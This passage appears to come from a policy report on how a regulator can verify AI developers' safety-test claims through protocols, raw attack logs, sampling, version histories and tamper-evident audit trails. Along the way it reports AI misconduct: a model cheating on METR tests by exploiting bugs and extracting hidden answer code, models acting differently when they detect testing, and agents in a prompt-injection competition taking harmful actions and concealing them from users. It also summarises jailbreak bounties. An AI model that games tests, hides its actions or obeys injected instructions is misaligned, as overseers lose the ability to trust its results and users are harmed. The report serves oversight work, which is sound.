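METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, showed how much a scoring rule can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The test measured a capability, not a safeguard. The capability was the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete half the time. Task length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

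GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
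|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks in the test take a person 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is a reason to include the exact instructions in a protocol.

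The textbook answers in the version 4.2 dispute raise the same problem. Suppose ten of the tester's 12 successes are textbook answers. The attack success rate is 6% if they count as successes and 1% if they count as harmless. Excluding them leaves two successes in 190 attempts, which is also about 1%. Even the 1% result would not prove the developer's claim, because two successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

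### The Code's requirements for a sound test

The Code requires signatories to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which Samwald and colleagues define as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible for the test setting. Signatories can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, graders who do not know which version produced an answer, and evidence that they kept test material out of training. A filter tested on the same 300 requests it was trained on may do very well on those and badly on others.

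A test has external validity if its results are a good guide to what happens outside it. A signatory can show this by describing how the test differed from real use. If employees tested version 4.2 with single messages in English, the score would be a poor guide to what happens when a user spreads a request over 20 messages in three languages.

Some models can also tell when someone is testing them and behave differently, so Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioral tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides them throughout the test leaves the same record as one that has none. They accept behavioral tests as sufficient for narrower claims about robustness, and the 99-in-100 claim appears to be one of these.

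Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A signatory can give the AI Office secure access to this material, or have an independent laboratory repeat the test. Repeating a test does not correct flaws in its design, so a second laboratory that uses the same lenient grader will probably get the same inflated score.

These are all examples of how signatories may show rigor. The Code does not set a minimum number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers more detailed, though preliminary, advice for each stage of a test of a general-purpose AI model, from design to documentation.

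Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to weaken its refusals. The more a signatory relies on a safeguard to justify a release, the broader and deeper the test must be. If version 4.2 can produce instructions for building a weapon and the filter is the main safeguard keeping them from users, 300 attempts by employees are weak evidence. A smaller test may be enough if the model can't produce such instructions even without the filter.

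Two other passages help a regulator judge whether the testers tried hard enough. When testers try to bring out a model's full abilities, Appendix 3.2 requires them to match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. Appendix 3.4 says that testers should have enough time, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Neither passage sets a number of hours for attacking a filter. But the AI Office has good grounds to ask why a developer's red team spent only one afternoon on the filter if the developer's risk scenario involves a well-funded group.

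The Model Report can include as few as five random samples per evaluation. If a filter fails 1% of the time, five samples have only about a 5% chance of containing a failure. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so in a dispute like this one.

### A proposal for reproducible safety claims

The Code gives signatories a lot of freedom in how they show that a test is reproducible. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who claim that a model is safe enough to release, or that its safeguards are adequate, would have to supply the material needed to check that claim. For a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", they would provide the prompts, the grading method and the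 exact model version tested.

Researchers would also have to state which system they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards active, and what uncertainty remains. If the material is too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel could review it. Researchers who cannot share it even with a panel could still mention the result as context, but not as proof that a model is safe to release.

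In an invented example, a developer tests its model with 2,400 requests. The panel finds the developer's claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but notes that the AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 requests. The developer had acknowledged these disagreements but left them out of its calculation. For version 4.2, that omission would be a serious flaw, because if a filter fails 1% of the time and the grader is wrong 8% of the time, the grader's mistakes outnumber the real failures by eight to one.

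NeurIPS could enforce this rule only against researchers who want to publish there. The AI Office can demand the same material from any provider of a general-purpose model, so it could apply the standard without waiting for NeurIPS.

### Fixing the protocol in advance

A developer that writes its protocol after the test can choose the rules that give the best score. It can also run several tests and publish only one. Suppose a filter lets through 3% of attacks. In a test with 100 attempts, it will stop 99 or more about 19% of the time. If the developer runs five such tests and publishes the best, it has a 66% chance of reporting a score of at least 99 in 100. Every attempt in the published test would be real, so a regulator who inspected only that test would not find the problem.

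An AI developer could file its protocol with the AI Office before testing, much as medical researchers register the plans for their clinical trials. It could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that others could later check that the text had not changed. The protocol would need to include the number of attempts, the grading instructions and the rules for excluding results. It would also have to say when testing ends, because testers could otherwise stop as soon as the score looked good. Appendix 3 of the Code does not require any of this in advance.

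The main objection to fixed protocols is that they go out of date. Attackers invent new methods, and developers can train their filters to stop the old ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that AI models have often already seen the material in standard benchmarks, and that a fixed set of questions cannot cover every new danger. Reusing last year's attacks might also break the Code's rule on state-of-the-art testing.

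The objection holds for fixed lists of attacks but is much weaker against fixed rules. A protocol can specify the testers' hours, skills and tools, the number of tries and the grading instructions, while letting the testers choose their attacks. It can also draw new requests from a pool the developer has never seen. When the rules need to change, the developer can test the same filter under the old and new versions to show how much of any difference in scores comes from the protocol.

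Letting testers choose their attacks makes scores harder to reproduce, because one team may be much more skilled than another. Using two independent teams and reporting their scores separately would give the AI Office some idea of how much the results depend on skill. The cost of a second team is reasonable when a release depends on the safeguard, but may be too high for a minor update.

Testers also need time to explore without a fixed plan, which the Code requires as part of model evaluation. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming can reveal unexpected weaknesses even if nobody calculates a rate. Developers should report such findings separately from the score. If a tester discovers a trick that defeats version 4.2's filter every time, the earlier score of 99 in 100 may still be accurate for attackers who do not know the trick, but the filter will not stop those who do.

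### The minimum contents of a protocol

Before the AI Office relies on a score, it should have at least the following information:

| Field | What the developer has to specify |
|---|---|
| System tested | The exact version, filter settings and other active safeguards |
| Requests | Where they came from, how the testers selected them, and whether anyone used them in training |
| Attackers | Their skills, hours, tools and knowledge of the filter |
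| Attempts | What counts as one attempt, the number of tries per request, and whether attackers can learn from refusals |
| Success | Written grading instructions with examples, including borderline answers |
| Grader | Who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader made each kind of error on this model |
| Exclusions | How the testers treat cheating, technical faults and disputed answers |
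| Calculation | How the testers combined the verdicts, and the uncertainty of the result |
| False refusals | The share of harmless requests blocked at the same filter settings |
| Timing | When the developer fixed the protocol, what it changed later, and how many tests it ran in total |

If some of this information is missing, the AI Office may still be able to use the test. If the developer has kept the answers from version 4.2's test, two experts can grade them again, and a complete attack log would show how many tries each request received. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a flawed test often cannot be corrected afterwards without such detailed records. Some flaws cannot be corrected even with these records. For example, if the developer trained the filter on the test requests, the AI Office needs a new test with different requests.

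## Raw red-team results and attack logs

Suppose again that the developer of version 4.2 ran 300 attempts in its internal test, and that its grader marked all of them as blocked. To check that result, the AI Office has to read what the testers typed and what the model answered. The attack log records these exchanges for every attempt, including failed ones, along with the times and the version attacked. The raw results also include grading sheets, testers' notes and any reports the developer rejected.

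### What developers leave out of summaries

A summary usually reduces a red-team exercise to a few totals. In late 2025 Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, held a public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several leading developers. Participants tried to take over AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails, code and web pages. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%.

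Participants saw the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. Of those submitted, 12.8% succeeded. Nobody judged the 203,954 unsubmitted attempts, which count as failures in the published rates. Most of them probably did fail, since participants were competing for prizes and had a strong incentive to submit any success. But some participants may have missed a success or given up on an attack that needed one more change. A regulator with the full log could grade a sample of the unsubmitted attempts to check for both.

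The log also contains partial successes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and kept it out of its final answer to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the conditions for the final answer, so its published rate is 8.5%. For a bank whose agent has just sent money to a stranger, 16% is arguably the more important figure. The final answers also had to score above 7 on a 0–10 scale, a cut-off the organizers took from earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data. Anyone with the answers could check how much the results depend on that cut-off.

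A single transcript can mislead in either direction. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many of the attacks failed. Likewise, an attack that a filter blocked once may get through on the next try. Red teams often don't find out. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, expert red-teaming takes so much work that testers usually try each scenario only once.

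### Hours and counts in published exercises

The red-teaming hours that developers report are often estimates. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, to test a filter meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates their total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated this range with a survey that paid $50 per response and cost just under $3,000, so they had fewer than 60 responses.

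*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimated the red-teaming hours for later versions of the filter from participants' activity on the system, in five-minute blocks. This excludes time spent planning attacks on paper. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the version that Anthropic built for everyday use and made about 198,000 attempts. That is nearly two attempts a minute, so participants probably used scripts for some of them. Anthropic does not appear to have released the transcripts.

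Red-teaming produced one "high-risk" finding, which took 30 hours to discover. An attack counted as high-risk only if it got answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail the model would give without safeguards. An attack that got complete answers to only five questions would not have counted as high-risk. Language models did the grading.

Cunningham and colleagues note that this was the lowest rate of findings among the four systems they tested. The previous system had five high-risk findings in 569,000 attempts. If the new one were no better, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one finding about half the time, so these counts are weak evidence of improvement. Partial successes could be much stronger evidence, for example if hundreds of attacks on the older system had answered three or four questions and hardly any on the new one did. A regulator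 would need the raw results to make that comparison.

Public accounts of the AI Security Institute's tests also tend to report results in hours. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

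Such figures depend heavily on what the testers ask for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the Institute's red team describes a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Developers had put their effort into the narrow set, so a model like this can look very robust in its system card. The claim for version 4.2 covers help with "a weapon". If all 300 test requests concerned biology, a regulator could see from the log that nobody had tested the filter on explosives.

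### Findings that developers drop before publication

A developer can mislead people by leaving out a finding, even if everything it publishes is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues write that no single attack in the bounty on their earlier system produced detailed answers to all eight questions. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic deserves credit for including the footnote. Without it, the description of the bounty would still have been correct, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

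In the Code, Samwald and colleagues try to prevent this kind of omission by requiring the Model Report to contain all relevant evaluation results. A signatory therefore can't report only its best test, but it can still argue that a test isn't relevant. Suppose the developer of version 4.2 had also tested the filter in July, when 9 of 300 attempts got through, and then retrained it before the clean test in August. It might leave out the July test, arguing that the test concerned a different filter. But the AI Office would have good reasons to want the July log. The nine successful attacks might involve the weakness that the outside tester reported on 11 August, and the developer might have trained the filter on the July requests and reused them in the August test.

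Rejected reports are also worth examining. In the GPT-5.3-Codex campaigns, expert labellers confirmed fewer than half of the testers' reports, and their reasons for not confirming the rest would show how strictly they read the policy.

Some bounties keep testers' results secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions, and placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Secrecy makes sense for attacks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it also means testers can't publicly correct a developer who describes their results too favorably.

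A regulator can check for missing results. Bounty payments are especially useful, because a company that paid for a partial success must have considered it one at the time. Its accounts will show the date and amount, even if the finding appears in no report. The AI Office can also ask testers for their own copies of the records.

The regulator should also ask the outside tester who made the accusation for raw results and attack logs. If the tester made 2,000 attempts on version 4.2 and published only the 200 that went best, the true success rate could be below 1%.

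### The five-sample rule

The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a little raw material without being asked. Under point (1)(f) of Measure 7.3, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also include any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more random samples, signatories must provide a "sufficiently large number".

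Five samples are enough to show what kind of test the developer ran. If all five requests are crude, or all five conversations end after one message, the AI Office knows what to ask about next. But five samples will rarely reveal occasional grading mistakes. Suppose 3 of the 300 transcripts marked "blocked" were really successes. Five random samples would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the AI Office would need 189 samples. Larger numbers of mistakes are easier to find:

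| Successes wrongly marked "blocked", out of 300 | Real success rate in the test | Chance that five samples include at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 189 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 16% | 77 |
| 30 | 10% | 41% | 28 |

Even three mistakes would raise the upper confidence bound on the filter's failure rate from about 1% to about 2.6%, and the test would no longer support the developer's claim.

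For a test this small, the AI Office should read every transcript. At ten minutes each, that would take one expert 50 hours, which is not much work for a ruling that could lead to a fine.

A regulator has to sample logs like Anthropic's. Sampling works well on them because the number of verdicts to check depends mostly on how common mistakes are and hardly at all on the length of the log. If 1% of the verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 299 verdicts has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, whether the log holds 20,000 attempts or 198,000.

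But random sampling is a poor way to find a rare but serious attack. If such an attack accounts for ten of 198,000 transcripts, a sample of 299 has only about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. To find it, the AI Office would have to search the log. It could run a second automatic grader over every transcript and have experts read those on which the two graders disagree, plus a random selection of the rest in case both graders made the same mistake. The AI Security Institute calibrates its automatic graders against human experts' scores, which would be a sensible precaution here too.

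Under the Code, the signatory draws the samples. The AI Office would do better to request a numbered list of all attempts and draw the samples itself, although this only works if the signatory can prove that the list is complete.

The rule may also leave out bug bounties. It covers model evaluations, while the Code mentions bounties elsewhere, as one way of monitoring a model after release, so a signatory could argue that it owes no samples from a bounty. This argument is weak if the signatory cites the bounty as proof that its filter works, since the bounty then serves as an evaluation. Even if the argument succeeds, the AI Office can request the transcripts under Article 91 of the AI Act.

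### Patient-level data in medicines regulation

Medicines regulators face a similar choice between summaries and raw data. The US Food and Drug Administration receives data on individual patients in clinical trials and can repeat a company's analysis. The European Medicines Agency has relied mainly on companies' own trial reports. Companies send it summaries, or lists of patient data as PDF files, which can hinder analysis and slow evaluation, according to the agency's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. The agency can ask for the underlying data, but it does not routinely receive them in a form its statisticians can use.

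In 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies could volunteer such data. The European Medicines Agency's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% of respondents saw some added value for assessing medicines, and 93% saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. The benefits they named for assessment included insights missing from the summaries and fewer questions to the companies, because assessors could find some answers in the data.

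None of this shows how many errors regulators catch by using patient-level data. The interim report doesn't count mistakes found or decisions changed, and a favorable survey cannot replace that count. Companies took part voluntarily, so those with weak data had little reason to join. By November 2024 the pilot had covered only nine applications, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024). Comparing American and European decisions on the same drugs would not show how many errors were caught either, because the two agencies apply different laws and often decide at different times.

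The pilot offers more guidance on how to use raw data. Participants found detailed analysis most valuable for complex applications and for medicines whose benefits and risks were in dispute. The agency therefore suggested simple standard analyses for every application and deeper ones for a selected few. The AI Office could similarly check a modest sample from every Model Report and ask for the full log when someone disputes a claim. The agency found no evidence that the extra work had impaired its assessments, but it did need more staff with statistical and programming skills. It also found that data in a standard format were easier to review. A developer could technically comply with a request by handing over 300 transcripts as scanned pages, but these would be much harder to search.

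The comparison with drug trials has limits. A trial follows a known group of patients, and reanalyzing its data can correct many mistakes in the company's conclusions. Reanalyzing an attack log can correct the grading, but it can't show what a more skilled attacker would have achieved. The AI Office can't learn from the 300 transcripts for version 4.2 whether attacks that the developer's testers never thought of would have worked.

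### Objections to handing over raw records

Sampling and automatic grading mostly deal with any objection from developers that their logs are too long for anyone to read. Replacing testers' names with codes resolves most privacy concerns, but a developer should give each tester the same code throughout, because a regulator needs to know whether many people found a weakness or one person found it repeatedly. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attacks that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. For four of the families, every attack came from a single participant.

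The danger of leaks is a more serious objection, especially because an attack on one model often works on others. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. If one developer's log leaked from the AI Office, it could expose that developer's competitors as well.

The competition's organizers dealt with this by giving different groups different amounts of data. They published the test environment and 95 attacks on an openly available model, none of which worked on any of the closed models. Each developer that took part received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and the British and American government institutes received the full dataset. Dziemian and colleagues do not list the AI Office among the recipients, but it could ask each provider for its share. More such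 data should exist by now, since Gray Swan had held five further rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that giving auditors inside AI companies access to logs and test results makes an audit more reliable but raises the security risk. They suggest tiers of access, closed rooms and time limits. A regulator could view the log under similar arrangements without taking a copy away. Some risk would remain, but the developer already takes most of it by storing the log.

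The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure could make testing less candid. A tester who expects a regulator to read every note may write fewer of them and report doubts by phone. A manager may narrow the scope of a test, or end it after the first successful attack, to keep the list of failures short. Companies may route tests through lawyers in the hope of keeping the results confidential. In each case the regulator would receive more records but learn less from them, and the developer might miss weaknesses it would otherwise have fixed. No study cited here measures the size of this effect, but it is plausible because an honest and thorough red team produces the kind of record that looks worst in a dispute.

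The Code limits how far signatories can cut back on testing, because it requires more thorough tests of the safeguards they rely on most. A short attack log with no partial successes or abandoned ideas would suggest that the testers had not tried very hard. The AI Office could further encourage thorough testing by making clear that it won't treat a weakness as a breach merely because a red team found it. Signatories to the Code similarly agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

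Any such protection should depend on what the developer did after learning of a weakness. If the AI Office promised never to use red-team records against the company that produced them, a developer could record every weakness, fix none of them and be better protected than a competitor that had never looked. For version 4.2, a record showing that the developer received the warning on 11 August, reproduced the weakness and repaired the filter before release should count in its favor. If the record shows that the developer reproduced the weakness and released the model anyway, the AI Office must be able to use it against the developer.

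Outside testers need protection from developers too. Measure 3.5 of the Code forbids signatories to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the signatory's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. Under that procedure, the signatory can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

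If the outside tester in the version 4.2 case qualifies as an independent evaluator, the developer could normally have delayed publication of the August warning only until about 22 September. A permanent nondisclosure agreement would be hard to reconcile with this limit, unless the findings were dangerous enough to justify the exception. It is unclear whether participants in a private bounty count as independent evaluators under the measure. Even if they don't, a signatory's bounty terms could always allow them to give their findings to the AI Office. The developer would lose little secrecy, because the AI Office can demand the same records from it directly. Testers would also know that someone outside the company could read what they found.

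## Version histories and proof that records are complete

Suppose the attack log from the developer's August test, which recorded 300 blocked attempts, shows that the testers put the new filter in front of version 4.1 because version 4.2 was not finished. The developer then released version 4.2 and cited the August result. Even if the graders made no mistakes, the test may be poor evidence about version 4.2.

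### What a test result applies to

A chatbot consists of a model and the instructions, filters and settings around it, which together are called a configuration. A change to any part can alter how many attacks get through. Engineers identify the parts that are files with a cryptographic fingerprint, or digest, which changes whenever the file does.

| Part | A change that could void the test result | Record that identifies the part |
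|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the model's parameters) | Further training makes the model refuse less often | Digest of the weight files |
| System prompt | The developer deletes an instruction to refuse weapons questions | Dated text of the prompt |
| Filter | Retraining on new attacks makes it miss some old ones | Digest of the filter's files |
| Cut-off | A looser setting lets more attacks through | History of the settings file |
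| Tools | Web search brings in text that the filter does not read | Dated list of tools and their versions |
| Access tier | Vetted customers get a weaker filter than the public | Access rules and the tier of each account |

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that governance rules focus on the model itself, while many changes after release affect the system around it. Developers can also send some users' questions to a different model or let the chatbot and the programming interface diverge. None of this has to change the name customers see. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times.

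Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine developers disclose. All nine offered dated or numbered version names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently stood for. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it offered was the one described in its safety documents. A single rater scored the developers, although a co-author audited the evidence. The survey covered only public information, so the AI Office should be able to find out more by demanding internal records.

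An outside tester who saved only the general model name cannot rebut the developer's claim that the attacks were run on an older configuration. Some interfaces also return a "system fingerprint", a code for the setup that produced an answer, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists pairs of model names that share some of these codes. The code alone may therefore not identify the model.

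Test results also become outdated even when the configuration stays the same. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance from model tests decays quickly because attackers keep finding new methods, while findings about access controls or board oversight last longer. A perfect version history would show that the August test covered the right filter, but the test would not include attack methods found since then.

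### Whether the version 4.1 result carries over

The developer could argue that it tested the filter and that the filter did not change between versions. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5.3-Codex. The AI Office can check much of the developer's argument.

The AI Office should first compare the digests of the filter's files and the settings used in the August test with those in use on 1 September. If they differ, the test result does not apply to the September filter without further evidence. If they match, the AI Office needs to know what stopped each attempt. For example, the filter might have blocked 200 of the 300 prompts before they reached the model, blocked 70 of the model's answers, and let through 30 answers in which version 4.1 refused to help.

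With the same settings, the filter should block the same 200 prompts whichever model is behind it, and the developer can confirm this by running them again. The other 100 results depended on what version 4.1 wrote. Version 4.2 might word its answers in a way the filter misses, or help where version 4.1 refused. In the worst case, all 100 attempts, a third of the test, would succeed.

Repeating those 100 attempts on version 4.2 would take little work, even if each were run several times because answers vary. If they all failed again, the AI Office could accept that the August attacks do not work on version 4.2. It still could not conclude that the filter stops 99% of new attacks, because the testers had adapted their prompts to version 4.1's refusals and might have found other attacks that worked on version 4.2.

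The comparison should use records of what actually ran, because a configuration file shows only what the developer meant to deploy. If one group of servers failed to load the new filter on 1 September, the file would list the new filter, but some users would still have had the old one. Zhao makes the same point about checking that a deployed AI agent is the one its operator documented, which an auditor does by comparing the identifiers in the agent's run records with those of the documented model, tools and controls. The best record would be a filter log that includes, for every decision, the digest of the filter and settings that produced it.

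### When the Code requires an updated Model Report

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, signatories must update their Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give five kinds of example:

- a condition that the provider itself had named as undoing its reasoning has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer
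- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially wrong, or have materially improved the methods for testing models

The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. But if the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete both the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The assessment need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". A developer that treated version 4.2 as an update could therefore rely on the version 4.1 test, but it would have to be able to defend that choice.

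Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. For version 4.2, that would mean by 1 March 2027. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk identified. Each updated report contains a changelog with a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the report changed. The AI Office normally gets access within five business days of the signatory confirming the update.

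The changelog gives the report's version number and date. If the developer changes its filter on 20 September and updates the report on 1 March, the changelog is only required to give the March date. The AI Office would need the developer's internal history to learn what the filter was doing between those dates.

None of the five examples mentions a change to a filter. A change that greatly weakened the filter would still require an update, because the examples are not exhaustive and the safety case would no longer hold. The Code also lists a material drop in the effectiveness of safeguards as a reason to review the provider's whole safety framework. Small changes are harder to catch. Suppose the developer loosens the filter's cut-off five times over the winter, and each change lets through 30% more attacks than the one before. The share of attacks that get through would rise from 0.8% to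 about 3%, although the developer could call each change immaterial. The developer might also claim the first exception to the six-month update, arguing that the filter changed but the model did not.

Improvements can also hide an earlier weakness. If the developer quietly repairs the filter in October, after the tester's report, the AI Office will find a strong filter when it runs its own test in November. Without a dated version history, it could not tell whether the filter was equally strong on 1 September.

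### Audit trails in US medicines regulation

US rules on electronic records in the medicines industry avoid this gap by requiring companies to record every change, whether or not anyone considers it material. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires secure, computer-generated audit trails for the electronic records it covers. The trail must show the date and time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record, and new entries may not hide old ones. Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and make it available to the Food and Drug Administration.

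The rule covers records, and a drug company must follow other procedures to change the medicine itself. For an AI filter, the record and the product overlap because the settings file is a record that also controls the filter. An audit trail for that file would show when each cut-off changed, along with the old and new values. Engineers already keep such histories for most software, so the extra work would mainly be protecting and retaining them.

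The American system is less strict than the comparison may suggest. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement, though companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in other rules. An audit trail also covers only what happens inside the system that keeps it, so if a technician runs a sample on a machine outside that system and throws away a result they dislike, the trail has no entry for it.

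### Altered entries and missing entries

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event that belongs in it. Developers can offer strong technical proof of integrity, which is easy to mistake for proof of completeness.

The usual method is a hash chain. Suppose entry 57 in the filter's change history records the cut-off set on 28 August, and entry 58 records a change on 20 September. The protection works in four steps:

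1. The system computes a digest of each entry together with the digest before it. In symbols, *h*₅₈ = H(entry 58, *h*₅₇), where H is the function that produces digests.
2. If somebody later edits entry 57, *h*₅₇ changes and no longer fits the value used for entry 58, so the chain breaks.
3. The developer signs the chain with a secret key. An outsider without the key cannot forge entries in the developer's name. The developer can still edit entry 57, recompute every later digest and sign the result again.
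4. To prevent that, the developer regularly sends the latest digest to another party, such as the AI Office. This is a checkpoint. If the developer rewrites anything older than the checkpoint, the chain no longer produces the digest that the AI Office holds.

A year of weekly checkpoints would fit in less than two kilobytes, because a common type of digest takes up 32 bytes. The AI Office could hold the checkpoints without seeing the entries. Checkpoints also prevent backdating, because an entry covered by Friday's checkpoint must have existed by Friday. However, entries written since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten.

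If an engineer loosened the cut-off on 3 September and nobody recorded it, entry 58 would still follow entry 57, the signatures would be valid and all the checkpoints would match. The chain protects only what the system wrote, so it cannot reveal a change that was never recorded. Zhao's proof about records written by the audited party also applies to checkpoints, so they cannot establish that the developer's own entries are complete.

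In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness, the software that runs an AI coding agent and records what it did. They then made the harness write false records in 28 runs, omitting one of the model's replies in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain still verified in every run. Records can also lose content without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran unmodified, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

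Careful reading does not reliably show whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, the model that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The team chose alterations that were hard to spot, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to notice.

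### Comparing the log with a second record

Zhao's remedy is to compare the log with a record that the logged system does not write. In the earlier email example, the agent's log, the approval log and the mail gateway's log have matching entries for one email. The approval came at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an attachment with the same digest to the approved recipient.

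The agent's log passes its signature and hash-chain checks. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves that email undecided until another record shows who sent it. The comparison still shows the auditor that a message is unaccounted for and where to look, which the signature could not do.

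An auditor has to compare the log and the second record in both directions. An event found only in the second record suggests an omission from the log, and an event found only in the log suggests a fabricated entry. Dai and colleagues made this comparison using a ledger kept outside the harness and rules they had fixed before the records existed. The check caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, though with that sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The tests also ran in a sandbox where the researchers controlled all traffic between harness and model, which a regulator looking at past events cannot arrange.

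For version 4.2, several outside parties may hold a useful second record:

- **A cloud company**, if the developer rents its servers, may have logged when new software went live.
- **Business customers** may have stored answers along with the version names returned with them.
- **The outside tester** should have the date, time and full text of each attempt.

If the cloud company's log shows new filter software on 3 September and the developer's history has no entry for that day, the history is incomplete. A match between the two records is weaker evidence that the history is complete, because the developer can change a cut-off in its own database without installing software, and the cloud company's log would not show that change.

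A record's independence also depends on who is under investigation. In Zhao's example, other teams in the agent's own company keep the gateway log and the approval log, which is good enough for checking the team that runs the agent. But when a regulator investigates the whole company, all three logs come from the party under investigation. Separate teams still make a record harder to falsify, because more people would have to cooperate, but the AI Office should give more weight to a record kept outside the company.

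US medicines rules also require a second set of records inside the company. Manufacturers have to log the use of major equipment, with the date, time, product and lot number, and an inspector can compare those logs with the batch records. An AI developer's nearest equivalent may be its computing bills. The developer would need to explain a test campaign that used a thousand hours of processor time but does not appear in its list of evaluations.

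### Tests inside protected hardware
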